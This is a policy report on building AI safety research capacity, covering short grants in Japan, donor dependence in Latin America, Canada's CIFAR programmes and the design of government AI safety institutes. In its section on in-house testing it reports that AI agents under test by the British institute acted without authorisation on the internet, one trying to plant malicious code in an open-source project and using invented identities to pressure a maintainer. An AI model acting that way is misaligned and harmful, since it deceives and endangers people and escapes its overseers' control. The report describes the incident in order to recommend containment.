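A researcher who has just finished a fellowship can turn down a company's offer only if somebody will fund safety work for longer than a few months. In Japan, most AI safety research grants have covered six to twelve months, and some researchers there have decided that the insecurity isn't worth it.

### Japan's missing salaries

Koskinen spent about 120 hours going through the finances and grant applications of Japan's AI safety groups. Koskinen has an interest in the resulting estimates, but the spreadsheet behind them is public. Excluding the government's institute, the groups will employ the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people in 2027 if nothing changes. Another $2.1 million would raise that to 44, including about 35 researchers and 10 other staff. Most of the researchers are already in the country. Shiba AI Lab, a Tokyo group that has presented work at two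 of the main machine learning conferences, has about 35 researchers and almost no budget.

Dividing $2.1 million among 41.5 new posts gives about $50,600 each, but Koskinen puts the cost of a mid-career researcher at $60,000. At that rate the posts would cost about $2.5 million, not counting computing. Junior or part-time posts may explain the gap, but a donor should ask. If the plan is not fully funded, Koskinen would cut the two research grants first, because a mix of smaller activities seems to make better use of Japan's opportunities. A donor who gives the stated minimum of $426,000 would therefore probably fund organisers more than researchers.

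The figure of 2.5 also leaves out people who already have salaries. Japan AISI's *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (2025) lists safety projects at three public research institutes, including a dataset for testing language models and a method of checking their answers against the web. Japan mainly lacks posts for people outside such institutes, many of whom came from abroad.

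Those people have tried to raise money. In 2026 Koskinen's contacts submitted 20 to 25 grant applications, and funders approved only tiny grants for event venues. Winning a grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours of work, and many people never apply because the odds look too low. Others know of only two foreign funders, or none. A few can't accept foreign money for visa, tax or banking reasons. Koskinen also concedes that some plans were too vague, and unsuccessful applicants may underestimate how much this hurt their chances.

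About a dozen of Koskinen's contacts left the field for lack of funding, including some who had completed competitive training programmes. Koskinen has talked to roughly a third of the community and guesses that the true number is two to four times as high. The estimate is uncertain because someone who asks about funding probably hears more often from people who failed to get it.

Tokyo has also lost the Technical AI Safety Conference, which took place there in 2024 and 2025 but moved in 2026 to Oxford, where it was a free one-day event with room for 300 people. The hosts were a university research group and Noeon Research, which had also helped organise the Tokyo conferences, and the sponsor was MATS (Technical AI Safety Conference, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*, 2026). Koskinen blames the move on the lack of funded organisations in Tokyo. Money was probably only part of the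 reason, since the founder of AI Safety Tokyo had moved back to Britain in late 2024.

In an earlier update on Manifund, AI Safety Tokyo said it lacked people with time more than it lacked money, but that money would let it employ someone full time. Most of its members are mid-career professionals, who care more about job security than students do. Countries without senior researchers need such people most, but a six-month grant doesn't offer the security that someone with a mortgage needs.

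### What a researcher costs in Tokyo

Koskinen argues that Japan is a bargain for donors. An average mid-career researcher there earns about 6.5 million yen ($40,000), and taxes, insurance and other employment costs add about 50%, for a total of $60,000. Entry-level safety research jobs in the United States pay about $80,000 to $110,000, or roughly $105,000 to $140,000 with a 30% overhead. By this estimate, an American post costs 1.8 to 2.3 times as much.

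The comparison is between an experienced researcher in Japan and a beginner in America. Comparing people at the same level would presumably make Japan look even cheaper, since experienced Americans earn more. But the Japanese figure is an average for researchers of all kinds, and a good machine learning researcher in Tokyo can probably earn much more at a company. A $40,000 salary may be too little for someone with an offer from London, though it may be enough for someone determined to live in Japan.

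The saving also depends on the exchange rate, which was about 160 yen to the dollar. At 120 yen, the same Japanese post would cost about $81,000, and the American one only 1.3 to 1.7 times as much. Rented chips cost much the same everywhere, so if each researcher also used $20,000 of computing a year, the ratio at 160 yen would fall to between 1.6 and 2.0. Japan would still be cheaper, but a donor who wants the posts to produce research also has to consider who will supervise the researchers.

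### What happens when the money stops

The best evidence on interrupted funding comes from American biomedicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, supports many laboratories with grants of four to five years that their leaders can apply to renew. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) looked only at grants that the NIH renewed, and found that the new money arrived over 30 days late in more than a fifth of cases. It used tax records to compare people in the affected laboratories with people whose funding had continued without a break.

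In laboratories with only one such grant, a delay made people 3 percentage points more likely to disappear from American employment records, an increase of about 40%. The rise was 6.1 points for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. About half of those who disappeared seem to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in any given year. Professors, whose universities gave them long contracts, were unaffected, as was everyone in laboratories with several grants.

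Delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that people start leaving as soon as their pay is in doubt. One laboratory head described a technician who had already started another job by the time the money came.

This study is about late payments, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of short grants, but short grants do create more occasions for a gap. Someone who lives on six-month grants for five years needs nine renewals. If each has a one-in-five chance of coming late, as at the NIH, the chance of at least one gap is 87% (1 − 0.8⁹). The chance is 59% with one-year grants and zero with a single five-year grant. These figures assume that the funder always renews, which Tokyo's researchers can't count on.

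A survey of American professors, Myers and Tham's *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), seems to point the other way. When choosing between hypothetical grants, the professors cared much more about size than length, and on average would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. The study models a grant's value as proportional to *A*^0.8 × *D*^0.2, where *A* is the amount and *D* the duration, so doubling the amount raises the value by 74% and doubling the duration raises it by 15%. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had permanent posts.

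The two studies are compatible because universities paid the professors' salaries, so when their grants ended, they lost students and equipment but kept their jobs. An independent researcher in Tokyo loses both income and research funding when a grant ends. A funder can therefore safely give a professor a one-year grant for an experiment, but should pay for several years when the grant is somebody's salary.

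At $60,000 per post per year, $2.1 million pays for 35 people for one year or 11 for three. Koskinen's plan is closer to the first option. It assumes that the groups could grow by at least 25% a year after 2027, so donors would have to provide about $2.6 million the next year and $3.3 million the year after. Eleven secure posts would probably build more capacity than 35 that might end after twelve months, unless a second donor has already promised to keep funding the 35.

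Other protections cost less. A group of six could cover a three-month funding gap with a reserve of $90,000. It could also hold two grants that end in different years, as the unaffected American laboratories may have done. A funder could decide on renewal six months before a grant ends, which would cost it nothing and spare the staff a job search.

### One main donor in Latin America

Latin America has the same shortage of lasting posts and even less variety among its donors. The Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's AI safety work in 2026 believes that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has put roughly $800,000 into building capacity there. Open Philanthropy supported Condor Camp, for example, and gave Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-language organisation that works on global catastrophic risks, $110,000 for policy research and diplomacy in the European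 Union and Latin America.

A total of $800,000 is very little for a region this size. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the foundation's technical team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. The larger sums in Latin America, from a development bank and Amazon's cloud business, have gone to LatamGPT, the regional language model.

The national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI in general, but the Brazilian author found no funding line for AI safety at any of them. A group can still do safety research on a general grant, as the Goiás researchers did with money for a "digital human" project. But the council will decide whether to renew that grant based on the digital human work.

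Relying on one donor is risky because the money can stop for reasons unrelated to the work. According to the Brazilian author, the collapse of FTX in November 2022 led people in effective altruism to cancel outreach across the region. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, supplies much of AI safety's funding.

As an illustration, if a group's only donor had a 10% chance of withdrawing each year, the group would have a 41% chance of losing all its money within five years. With two such donors acting independently, the chance of losing both would be 17%. But AI safety donors may not be independent. Japan Today's *From Carnegie to Claude* reports that fortunes made in AI companies could produce some of the largest donations since Carnegie and Rockefeller. A fall in the value of those companies would hurt many of the new donors at once.

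Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the foundation directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025 and is relying less on its original donor. This makes the foundation more financially secure, but it helps a group in Bogotá less, because the group still depends on the judgement of one foundation's staff.

The other danger is that people will question whose agenda the research serves. Nearly all of Latin America's safety programmes depend on American philanthropy linked to effective altruism, and the Brazilian author thinks local institutions are understandably wary of seeming part of someone else's plan. Their wariness makes it harder to persuade a university to host a laboratory, which keeps the programmes dependent on foreign money. Donations from people who got rich from AI may make the problem worse, since critics will ask whether researchers can freely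 criticise companies whose shareholders pay them.

A small contribution from a local university, such as an office and a professor who chooses the questions, could make a foreign donor's money look more like support for local work. Publishing the grant agreement might also ease doubts about who controls the research, provided the agreement leaves the choice of topics to the researchers.

### Foreign foundations and national science councils

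Foundations are useful for work that no domestic funder will support yet. Coefficient Giving's programme, described in *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, invites projects that help society deal with advanced AI. Foundations can pay people without a university post, which most public funders can't, but they often pay for a specific event or a short period. For example, Open Philanthropy's $20,000 grant for the 2024 Australian AI Safety Forum paid for a single event. Applicants also have to share the foundation's view of which risks matter and be able to receive foreign money legally.

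National science councils have far more money and usually give it to established institutions. Japan's science and technology agency will support about 20 projects on AI for scientific research, initially with around 200 million yen each, according to fundsforNGOs' *JST Invites International Researchers for AI in Science Funding Initiative* (2026). That is about $1.25 million per project, so two projects would cost more than the whole gap Koskinen describes. Japan evidently has money for AI research and has chosen to spend it on other topics.

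Canada's government gave CIFAR, which also runs the national AI strategy, C$27 million for safety research. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in the first year. CIFAR has since added two more funding rounds.

| Round | Projects | Money per project | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst Grants, June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 | one year |
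| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 | – |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 a year | one year, perhaps two |
| Second Catalyst Projects, March 2026 | 8 | up to C$70,000 a year | up to two years |

The first grants covered topics such as finding weaknesses in language models and teaching AI agents to reason about social rules (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The two networks work on bias against dialects and on AI-generated material in court (Academica, *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*). The February round is part of a coalition led by the UK's AI security institute, and it also provides computing and expert support (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One of its projects uses statistics for rare events to estimate failures that ordinary tests would miss. A country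 can join a foreign programme and still pay researchers at its own universities.

Conditions on public money tend to leave out researchers without faculty posts. For the second Catalyst round, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) required every lead researcher to hold a faculty post at a Canadian university. A similar rule in Japan would exclude most of the people Koskinen is worried about. Computing could make up no more than 20% of a project's costs, or C$14,000 a year on a full grant. Grant holders had to report after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing.

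Governments also set priorities for the research they fund. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that the programme's directors said at the start that it would concentrate on known and emerging risks ahead of the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The second Catalyst round went to social scientists and humanities scholars, and Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, describes projects on political persuasion and Indigenous control of data. Many of these projects are valuable, but few are technical research. The priorities were never absolute, though, since the first round paid for Bengio's work on monitoring AI agents and the February round was entirely about alignment. Voters can at least challenge a government's priorities, which they can't do with a foreign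 donor's.

Canada's one-year grants work better than Tokyo's because they add to jobs that already exist. All ten of the first Catalyst projects included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a professor with long-term support. But each grant was also meant to support up to two postdoctoral researchers, who get no more security from one year of funding than they would in Tokyo. The second round's longer grants are an improvement, though C$70,000 a year won't cover much more than one salary.

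### Universities and companies

Universities offer the longest posts. A permanent professor can work for decades and supervise students who apply for their own scholarships. However, recruitment is slow, professors have to teach, and few independent researchers meet the strict academic requirements. Universities also need a reason to give a post to AI safety rather than to another subject.

Canada's AI chairs programme helps AI institutes and universities pay for professors and their laboratories. In May 2026 CIFAR committed its last C$24 million to 42 professors at nine universities, or about C$570,000 each, according to The Logic (2026). That brought the number of chairs to 143. The government then promised to raise it to nearly 200, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. The chairs cover AI in general,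 so they support safety research only if some of the holders choose to work on it.

A smaller country could try the same thing with a single post. A foundation might pay for the first five years of a safety lectureship on condition that the university makes it permanent. At Japanese costs, the foundation would pay about $300,000, and the university might then pay the salary for another 25 years. The university's promise needs to be in a contract, because a university in financial trouble will be tempted to let the post lapse.

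Companies pay well but choose what their staff work on. Ajay, the Tokyo engineer who wrote *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, works for a company with a government contract to build an environment for testing frontier models. Such a job offers safety work at a market salary, but it depends on the client ordering more. The salary also makes it possible for Ajay to do some unpaid independent research with Shiba AI Lab. A government that hires such companies could help by asking them to publish their methods and give staff some time for their own questions.

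Companies can also create an endowment, a fund that pays for work out of its investment returns. News On Japan's *University of Tokyo and TOPPAN Launch AI Innovation Research Center* describes a centre that will be funded this way, with 1 billion yen from TOPPAN, a Japanese company that wants to use AI to speed up its own development work. The centre isn't for safety research, but a safety donor could copy its funding model. If the fund could safely spend 4% a year, it would provide 40 million yen a year, enough for four researchers at Koskinen's estimate of cost, for as long as the investments held up. But the same 1 billion yen would employ about 20 people for five years, so an endowment makes sense mainly for the few senior posts that a country most needs to keep.

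### A local body that passes on grants

Koskinen wants a Japanese non-profit that would raise money abroad and divide it among local groups. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. If they each apply once to the non-profit, which then applies to the five funders, the total is 25. The non-profit could legally receive money that some individuals can't, and could build up a reserve to keep people employed between grants. Volunteers are already doing the paperwork, but no funder has committed.

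The local body would also know things a foreign grant-maker doesn't. *Regranting in 2026*, an essay in favour of giving part-time grant-makers a budget, argues that networks and geography limit what any professional can see. It suggests that many people's first $100,000 of grants would do more good than a professional's last $100,000. This seems plausible for Tokyo, where a researcher may be well known locally and unknown in California, but the essay doesn't test the method.

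Using a single applicant also makes everyone's funding depend on the same decisions. Suppose each application has a 10% chance of success. If 20 people apply separately to five funders, about eight of them will get something on average. If one body applies for all of them, there is a 59% chance that nobody gets anything. Koskinen expects a joint application to be stronger, which would improve those odds, but the groups would be wise to keep applying separately to a few funders.

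The planned overhead looks too low. Koskinen puts it at under 2% of $2.1 million, or less than $42,000, which wouldn't pay for one full-time person at $60,000. Reviewing applications, checking on about ten organisations and reporting to donors would probably take more staff time than that would buy. That work is worth paying for because the people who run a fund in a small community will know most of the applicants and may work with some of them.

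CIFAR has a similar role in Canada, passing government money on to researchers. Its safety research council and outside experts score proposals against published criteria, with 35% of the marks for potential benefit to society and 15% for the applicants' research record. A new fund in Tokyo could use the same arrangement and ask reviewers abroad to decide on any application from a group whose directors also run the fund.

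## Setting up a government AI safety institute

A ministry can create safety research posts that stay in the national budget, whereas foundations rarely promise a researcher more than a year or two of pay. Governments usually create these posts by founding an AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced AI. About a dozen governments, counting the European Union, have founded one or decided to. The largest institute employs more than 200 people, while others consist mostly of staff on loan from existing agencies.

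### From London to ten members

Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI in the spring of 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety. According to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 overview by the European think tank CFG, the government wanted the institute to work like a start-up inside a ministry. Within 81 days, the institute had published a progress report and hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies.

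The United States and Japan founded institutes in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul that May, a group of governments agreed to support more institutes and link them. This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

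Governments soon began dropping the word "safety" from the names of these bodies. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December, members of the Network met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The new name describes the Network's work more accurately, because its publications cover testing but not most other safety research, such as interpretability.

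Members mainly compare methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points they agreed on after San Diego. They agreed, for example, that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, report enough detail for others to repeat it, read samples of the model's answers to catch faults in the test, and consider different languages and cultures. They did not agree on how much of a dangerous test to publish, or on how flexible a standard report should be.

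In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance tells outside testers how to choose a benchmark, keep settings comparable, draw out a model's best performance and record what happened.

Three members also wrote papers on the questions left open in San Diego. The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible except hazardous datasets and ways of defeating safeguards. The French institute advised testers with little money to ask first which decision a test would inform and whether any result would change it, then to start with a light test and go further only if it finds something.

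A new institute can adopt these methods without spending a year inventing them. But it still needs people to run the tests, and membership in the Network doesn't provide them. Australia belonged to the Network for about a year before it announced its own institute, so a government's membership is weak evidence of its research capacity.

### India, China and Latin America

India's absence is the most surprising, because it hosted the international AI summit in February 2026, where the Network's members planned to meet. India announced its own institute in January 2025. The government coordinates universities, research organisations and companies that carry out the projects, instead of building a central laboratory. It had already chosen eight projects on trustworthy AI, most of them at universities, on topics such as making a trained model forget particular data.

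This design funds people who already supervise students, which suits a country with many AI researchers but few senior safety researchers. Its weakness is that each group has its own priorities, so a professor with a grant for one project may not set it aside to test a new model in the week before its release.

China also relies on existing organisations. Its counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, which links bodies such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai and promised support for developing countries. A government outside the Network may therefore have two sources of technical help, though accepting help from one could make the other more cautious about sharing sensitive results.

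No government in Latin America runs a working AI safety institute or belongs to the Network, even as an observer. Brazil said at the Paris summit in 2025 that it would create an institute focused on environmental uses of AI. The main AI bill before its Congress would require companies to report serious incidents, but it wouldn't create or fund an institute.

Two organisations in Rio de Janeiro, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed a Brazilian "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute". It would be a technical and advisory body, not a regulator, in a country that mostly uses frontier models developed abroad. Singapore's experience suggests that safety and opportunity can fit together, because companies there want reliable tests before they adopt AI. But an institute that also promotes AI may hesitate to publish bad news about a system that the government has just bought.

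The proposal has no legal mandate or budget yet. If it gets them, the institute could begin with work that Brazilians already do well. The Goiás researchers who built MiJaBench know how to test refusals in Portuguese, and nobody has built a Spanish test on the same scale. The institute could commission one from Goiás and a Spanish-speaking university, which would give it something to publish in its first year and give both universities a reason to hire people.

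### Germany and the choice of institution

Germany is still making the decisions that older institutes made in a hurry. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, and ministers formally announced it on 31 August. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "virtual" body at first, with a core drawn from two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, a regulator, covers safety.

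The core team was at work by early August, two months after the decision, and was talking to its French and British counterparts. That is as fast as Britain's start, which weakens the common view that only a new body can move quickly. CFG made a similar observation about Singapore, which adapted an existing centre and soon tested a frontier model. The EU AI Office, which also grew out of existing structures, was much slower. More than 100 days after its launch, it had no head of AI safety or chief scientist.

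Staff on loan from a cybersecurity agency can help an institute start quickly, but that alone doesn't build research capacity. They may be excellent at finding software flaws but have no experience of studying how models reason, and their home agency may want them back. Borrowing staff is a sensible first step if the government fixes a date for hiring its own researchers.

Germans also disagree about the institute's mandate. The original decision mainly concerned cyberattacks. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), the digital industry association Bitkom wants research only on threats from frontier models, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence would add privacy, employment, healthcare and policing. Some proposals also include biological weapons and loss of control over AI. The government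 has since promised a broader institute that will assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks, without saying what falls outside its mandate.

A small institute should probably start with a narrow mandate. If ten researchers have to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, hiring software and hospital systems, each topic gets two people, and one resignation leaves a topic with a single researcher. A wider mandate makes more sense for an institute that funds universities, because it can pay different groups to study different harms.

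The German institute will not regulate anyone. Supporters argue that companies will share models more freely with scientists who can't punish them. This separation from regulators may be hard to guarantee while part of the institute's core sits inside the Federal Network Agency. A clear rule about which findings the regulators may see would help.

An institute's legal form matters mostly because it determines pay. Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of a GmbH, a limited company that the federal government would own. Germany already uses this form for SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough inventions. South Korea's KIST, an independent foundation, recruited emigrants in the 1960s partly because it did not have to follow civil-service pay scales, and a German company might do the same on a smaller scale.

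Britain's institute has brought leading technical staff into government for less than companies offer, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. But those recruits also get to study models before release and have priority access to computing. An institute that can offer neither will have to rely more on salary, or on people who already want to live in the country.

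Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host the German institute. Berlin has the ministries, and Saarbrücken has a strong group of computer science institutes. For research capacity, being near a university probably matters more than being near the ministries, because staff can supervise doctoral students, while officials don't need to be nearby to read the institute's reports.

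### Japan's money and its missing researchers

Japan is the clearest example of a government that secured funding for its institute before finding the staff. The institute, which calls itself J-AISI, opened in February 2024 inside the IPA, a government agency for information technology. Twelve ministries and five research and technology bodies take part in it (J-AISI, 2026). A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy, a steering committee reviews projects, and three teams handle planning, evaluation and security. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

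According to the Cabinet Office briefing *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), Japan's AI safety institute had 31 staff, including people who also held posts at the IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. Its supplementary budget rose 23-fold, from ¥380 million for fiscal 2024 to ¥8.8 billion (about $55 million) for fiscal 2025. In December 2025 the prime minister told ministers to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. The official roadmap sets targets of 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but gives no date for reaching 200.

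Salaries will use little of this money. At Koskinen's estimate of $60,000 per post, 60 people would cost $3.6 million a year, under 7% of the total. Even at three times that rate, salaries would take less than a fifth. However, a supplementary budget is a one-off, so the institute can't safely rely on it to offer long-term jobs. The governing party asked for stable annual funding and for salaries above the civil-service scale. Officials were still working on the funding in April.

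Ministries are lending staff to the institute. The Cabinet Office planned for 13 officials to join for one or two years: three for management, one for relations with foreign institutes, five for industry-specific guidelines and certification, three for security, and one for a survey of how people use AI. These secondments may do a lot for the ministries, which will get back officials who understand AI, but they add very little to research because none of the 13 jobs is a research position. The institute is recruiting technical staff separately.

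Koskinen reported that the institute runs no grant programmes and has published no evaluations of frontier models. Official papers largely support both statements. Under METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry's plan for one of the funded programmes, money goes from the Cabinet Office through the ministry to the IPA, which then hires private companies. The institute also plans to commission research on robot safety from a national research body. So it pays outsiders only for work it specifies, and university groups and independent researchers cannot apply to it for funding to study their own questions.

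The plan's targets are one guide, one testing tool, three datasets, one evaluation program and a certification scheme. It sets no target for the number of people trained or employed, so a contractor could deliver everything on the list and then move its engineers to other clients.

The Cabinet Office judged J-AISI's evaluation work more harshly than Koskinen did. It wrote that the institute lacked the staff and money to build its own tools or run its own tests, and had therefore produced only guides for companies. Contractors such as NEC built its open-source testing tool, and a dataset it shared with other countries came from the National Institute of Informatics. The Cabinet Office also wrote that Japan's research institutes knew a good deal about AI safety but that J-AISI had not managed to coordinate them. However, J-AISI had led the Network's work on joint testing, so some of its staff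 had practised alongside more experienced testers.

By July the institute's list of products still consisted of guides on subjects such as data quality, incident response and attacking AI systems to find weaknesses. The Government of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), published that month, calls for the institute to start testing frontier models, hire technical staff and build a place to run the tests. J-AISI may therefore look quite different in two years. The ¥8.8 billion can certainly buy a testing environment, but whether it leaves Japan with more researchers depends on how much of the work goes to permanent staff and universities.

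About ¥336 million, less than 4% of the same sum, would cover the $2.1 million funding gap that Koskinen found among Japan's volunteer groups. J-AISI probably shouldn't hand out the money itself, because its staff are already overloaded. It could pay a science agency or a new non-profit to run an open competition, and lend two of its researchers as judges.

### Testing in-house or paying universities

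Other governments have divided the work differently. The table shows six arrangements and the funding each government first announced. Later budgets may be larger.

| Institute | Where it sits | First funding | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | An existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million in 2022 | University researchers and government agencies test AI together |
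| Canada | Federal innovation department | C$50 million over five years | Mostly grants through CIFAR, plus research in government laboratories |
| France (INESIA) | A partnership of existing public bodies | – | Cybersecurity, measurement and computer science agencies share projects |
| Australia | Federal industry department | About A$30 million | Staff test models and advise regulators |
| India | National AI programme | – | Universities and other partners carry out projects |
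| EU AI Office | European Commission | €46.5 million | Staff enforce the AI Act and evaluate general-purpose models |

Canada has gone furthest in funding outside researchers. CIFAR's C$27 million is more than half of its safety institute's first budget. Professors choose the questions within broad themes and keep their students. But the government can't tell a grant holder to examine a worrying model at short notice.

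Britain's institute is the main example of in-house work. According to the Japanese briefing, it had more than 200 staff in September 2025, including about 90 technical experts, and aimed to reach 300. Its staff built Inspect, free evaluation software that several other national institutes now use. Tools like this also build capacity elsewhere, since a doctoral student in Nairobi can download Inspect and run the same kind of test as a British official, if someone pays for access to the model.

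In-house testing also creates risks that a grant programme doesn't. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Wählisch describes how one tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. Staff had given the agents internet access and weren't actively monitoring them. The institute found the problem itself and published it. Since even the most experienced team in the Network had this problem, a new institute should begin with tests in which agents can't reach the internet, and add riskier ones only once it has staff dedicated to containment.

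Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the British institute not to become a research funder, because its technical staff are scarce and grant-making would distract them. This is reasonable in a country with other public funders, but much less convincing in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico, where no science council has a funding line for AI safety. In Canada, the institute sets the research themes and an experienced grant-making body handles the paperwork, so research is funded without technical staff having to administer grants.

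For a small country, a mixture of in-house staff and university posts may work best. As an illustration, suppose an institute has $3 million a year. Four senior researchers at $200,000 and ten juniors at $60,000 would cost $1.4 million. Computing, security and administration might take another $700,000. The remaining $900,000 would pay for 15 more junior posts at universities, each supervised by a local professor. An institute that spent everything in-house could hardly employ those 15 juniors, because its four senior researchers would have to supervise all 25.

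### How South Korea gets models to test

An institute needs access to models to run its own tests. Britain and the United States got early access to unreleased models through agreements with companies. Japan's October 2025 memorandum with Anthropic mainly covers sharing information, developing tests together and exchanging views on where AI is going. Early access is not among its main items, so an agreement with a company does not necessarily give an institute models to test.

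South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a government research institute for electronics and telecommunications, with plans for about 30 staff. A national AI law has since given it a statutory basis. The government is also running a competition in which Korean companies develop large general-purpose models with public support. The competition began with five teams in 2025 and eliminates some as it goes on. The institute tests every competing model for performance and safety every six months, and one of its representatives has said that very few safety institutes evaluate models repeatedly on a fixed schedule.

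Regularly testing successive versions of a model builds skills, because staff learn which of their methods were unreliable and can compare results over time. A researcher who has been through four rounds in two years will have experience that no guide can provide. The developers also work in the same language and time zone as the staff and want public support, which presumably makes them more willing to cooperate than a company in San Francisco.

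This approach has two drawbacks. The Korean models are less capable than the best American ones, so some dangerous abilities may not show up in them. And when test results influence who stays in a competition, companies have a reason to train for the test. The institute could reduce that problem by changing part of the test in each round and keeping that part secret until the companies submit their models.

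Countries without developers of their own can still test released models, open-weight models and the applications that local companies build on them. Singapore does a lot of this. A government can't learn about a model's risks before its release this way, but it doesn't need anyone's permission, and for most countries such testing is a better use of the first few years than negotiating for early access.

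### Kenya and what a small member can gain

Kenya is the Network's only African member and the only one that isn't a rich country. It joined at the start, in November 2024, before it had built a testing body close to the scale of Britain's or Japan's. Its main contribution has been a language and a setting that the other members lack. In 2025, for example, members jointly tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili.

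Membership in the Network gives Kenya a say in how others test AI, which matters because test methods tend to become standards. But it may not have given any Kenyan researcher a job. Kenya has university computer science departments and ILINA, which trains Africans mostly in governance and law, but few people who could supervise an evaluation team. One or two trained testers who travel to Network meetings could easily become the country's entire expertise.

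A modest next step would be a paid unit of three or four people at a university to test AI products that Kenyans already use, such as health or banking chatbots, in Swahili and other local languages. Testing released products needs little computing and no special access. Britain could help with supervision. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that he was opening the British institute's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A year-long placement in London for two staff would help Kenya more than another workshop, provided they have posts in Nairobi to return to.

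### Does an institute build capacity or absorb it?

A new institute gives a country more safety researchers if it recruits from companies or from neighbouring fields such as computer security. Hiring professors who already study AI safety only moves existing researchers to a better-known institution, and the country may lose their teaching.

A country with few research supervisors can lose a large share of its training places when a government institute hires them. Suppose a country has six senior researchers who can each supervise six juniors. If the institute hires two of them full time and doesn't let them take students, 12 of the 36 places disappear. The institute would have to train 12 juniors itself to make up for this, and government bodies that answer urgent requests from ministers are often poor places for the slow work of learning research. Joint appointments, such as three days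 a week at the institute and two at a university, would avoid most of the loss.

Japan's figures illustrate another kind of absorption. Someone who works at RIKEN and also holds a post at J-AISI appears in the institute's headcount, but the country has no more researchers than before. To find out whether its institute is adding capacity, a ministry should count only people who weren't already doing or supervising AI safety work.

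Britain's record is more encouraging. Its institute recruited from Google and OpenAI as well as from universities, and some of its staff later took what they had learned elsewhere. CFG lists David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, among the institute's early research leads. His move was a loss for London, but it shows that an institute can also build research capacity in other countries.

An institute's effect on research capacity also depends on what its staff do. According to Koskinen, J-AISI's employees mostly write guides and coordinate ministries, and many are too busy to think about the larger picture. A promising researcher could spend three years there and become a capable official instead of a better researcher. Reserving a fixed part of each researcher's time for their own publishable projects would help, as would letting staff publish without a minister's approval.

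Institutes may be most useful to a country's research capacity as customers for evaluations. They can create steady demand, which gives universities a reason to teach the subject and graduates a reason to study it. A test every six months, like South Korea's, provides much more predictable work than a single large contract.

### When companies, ministers or presidents stop cooperating

Nearly all the institutes depend on companies' goodwill for early access to models, and they can lose that access quickly. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute. Its stated reason was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted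 that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic hadn't submitted a model for testing.

The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain's institute went 17 days without access and has no legal power to compel any company to share a model. A gap that long can cover the whole period in which pre-release testing is useful. Britain has the largest institute and a close alliance with Washington, so a smaller country would presumably have even less influence.

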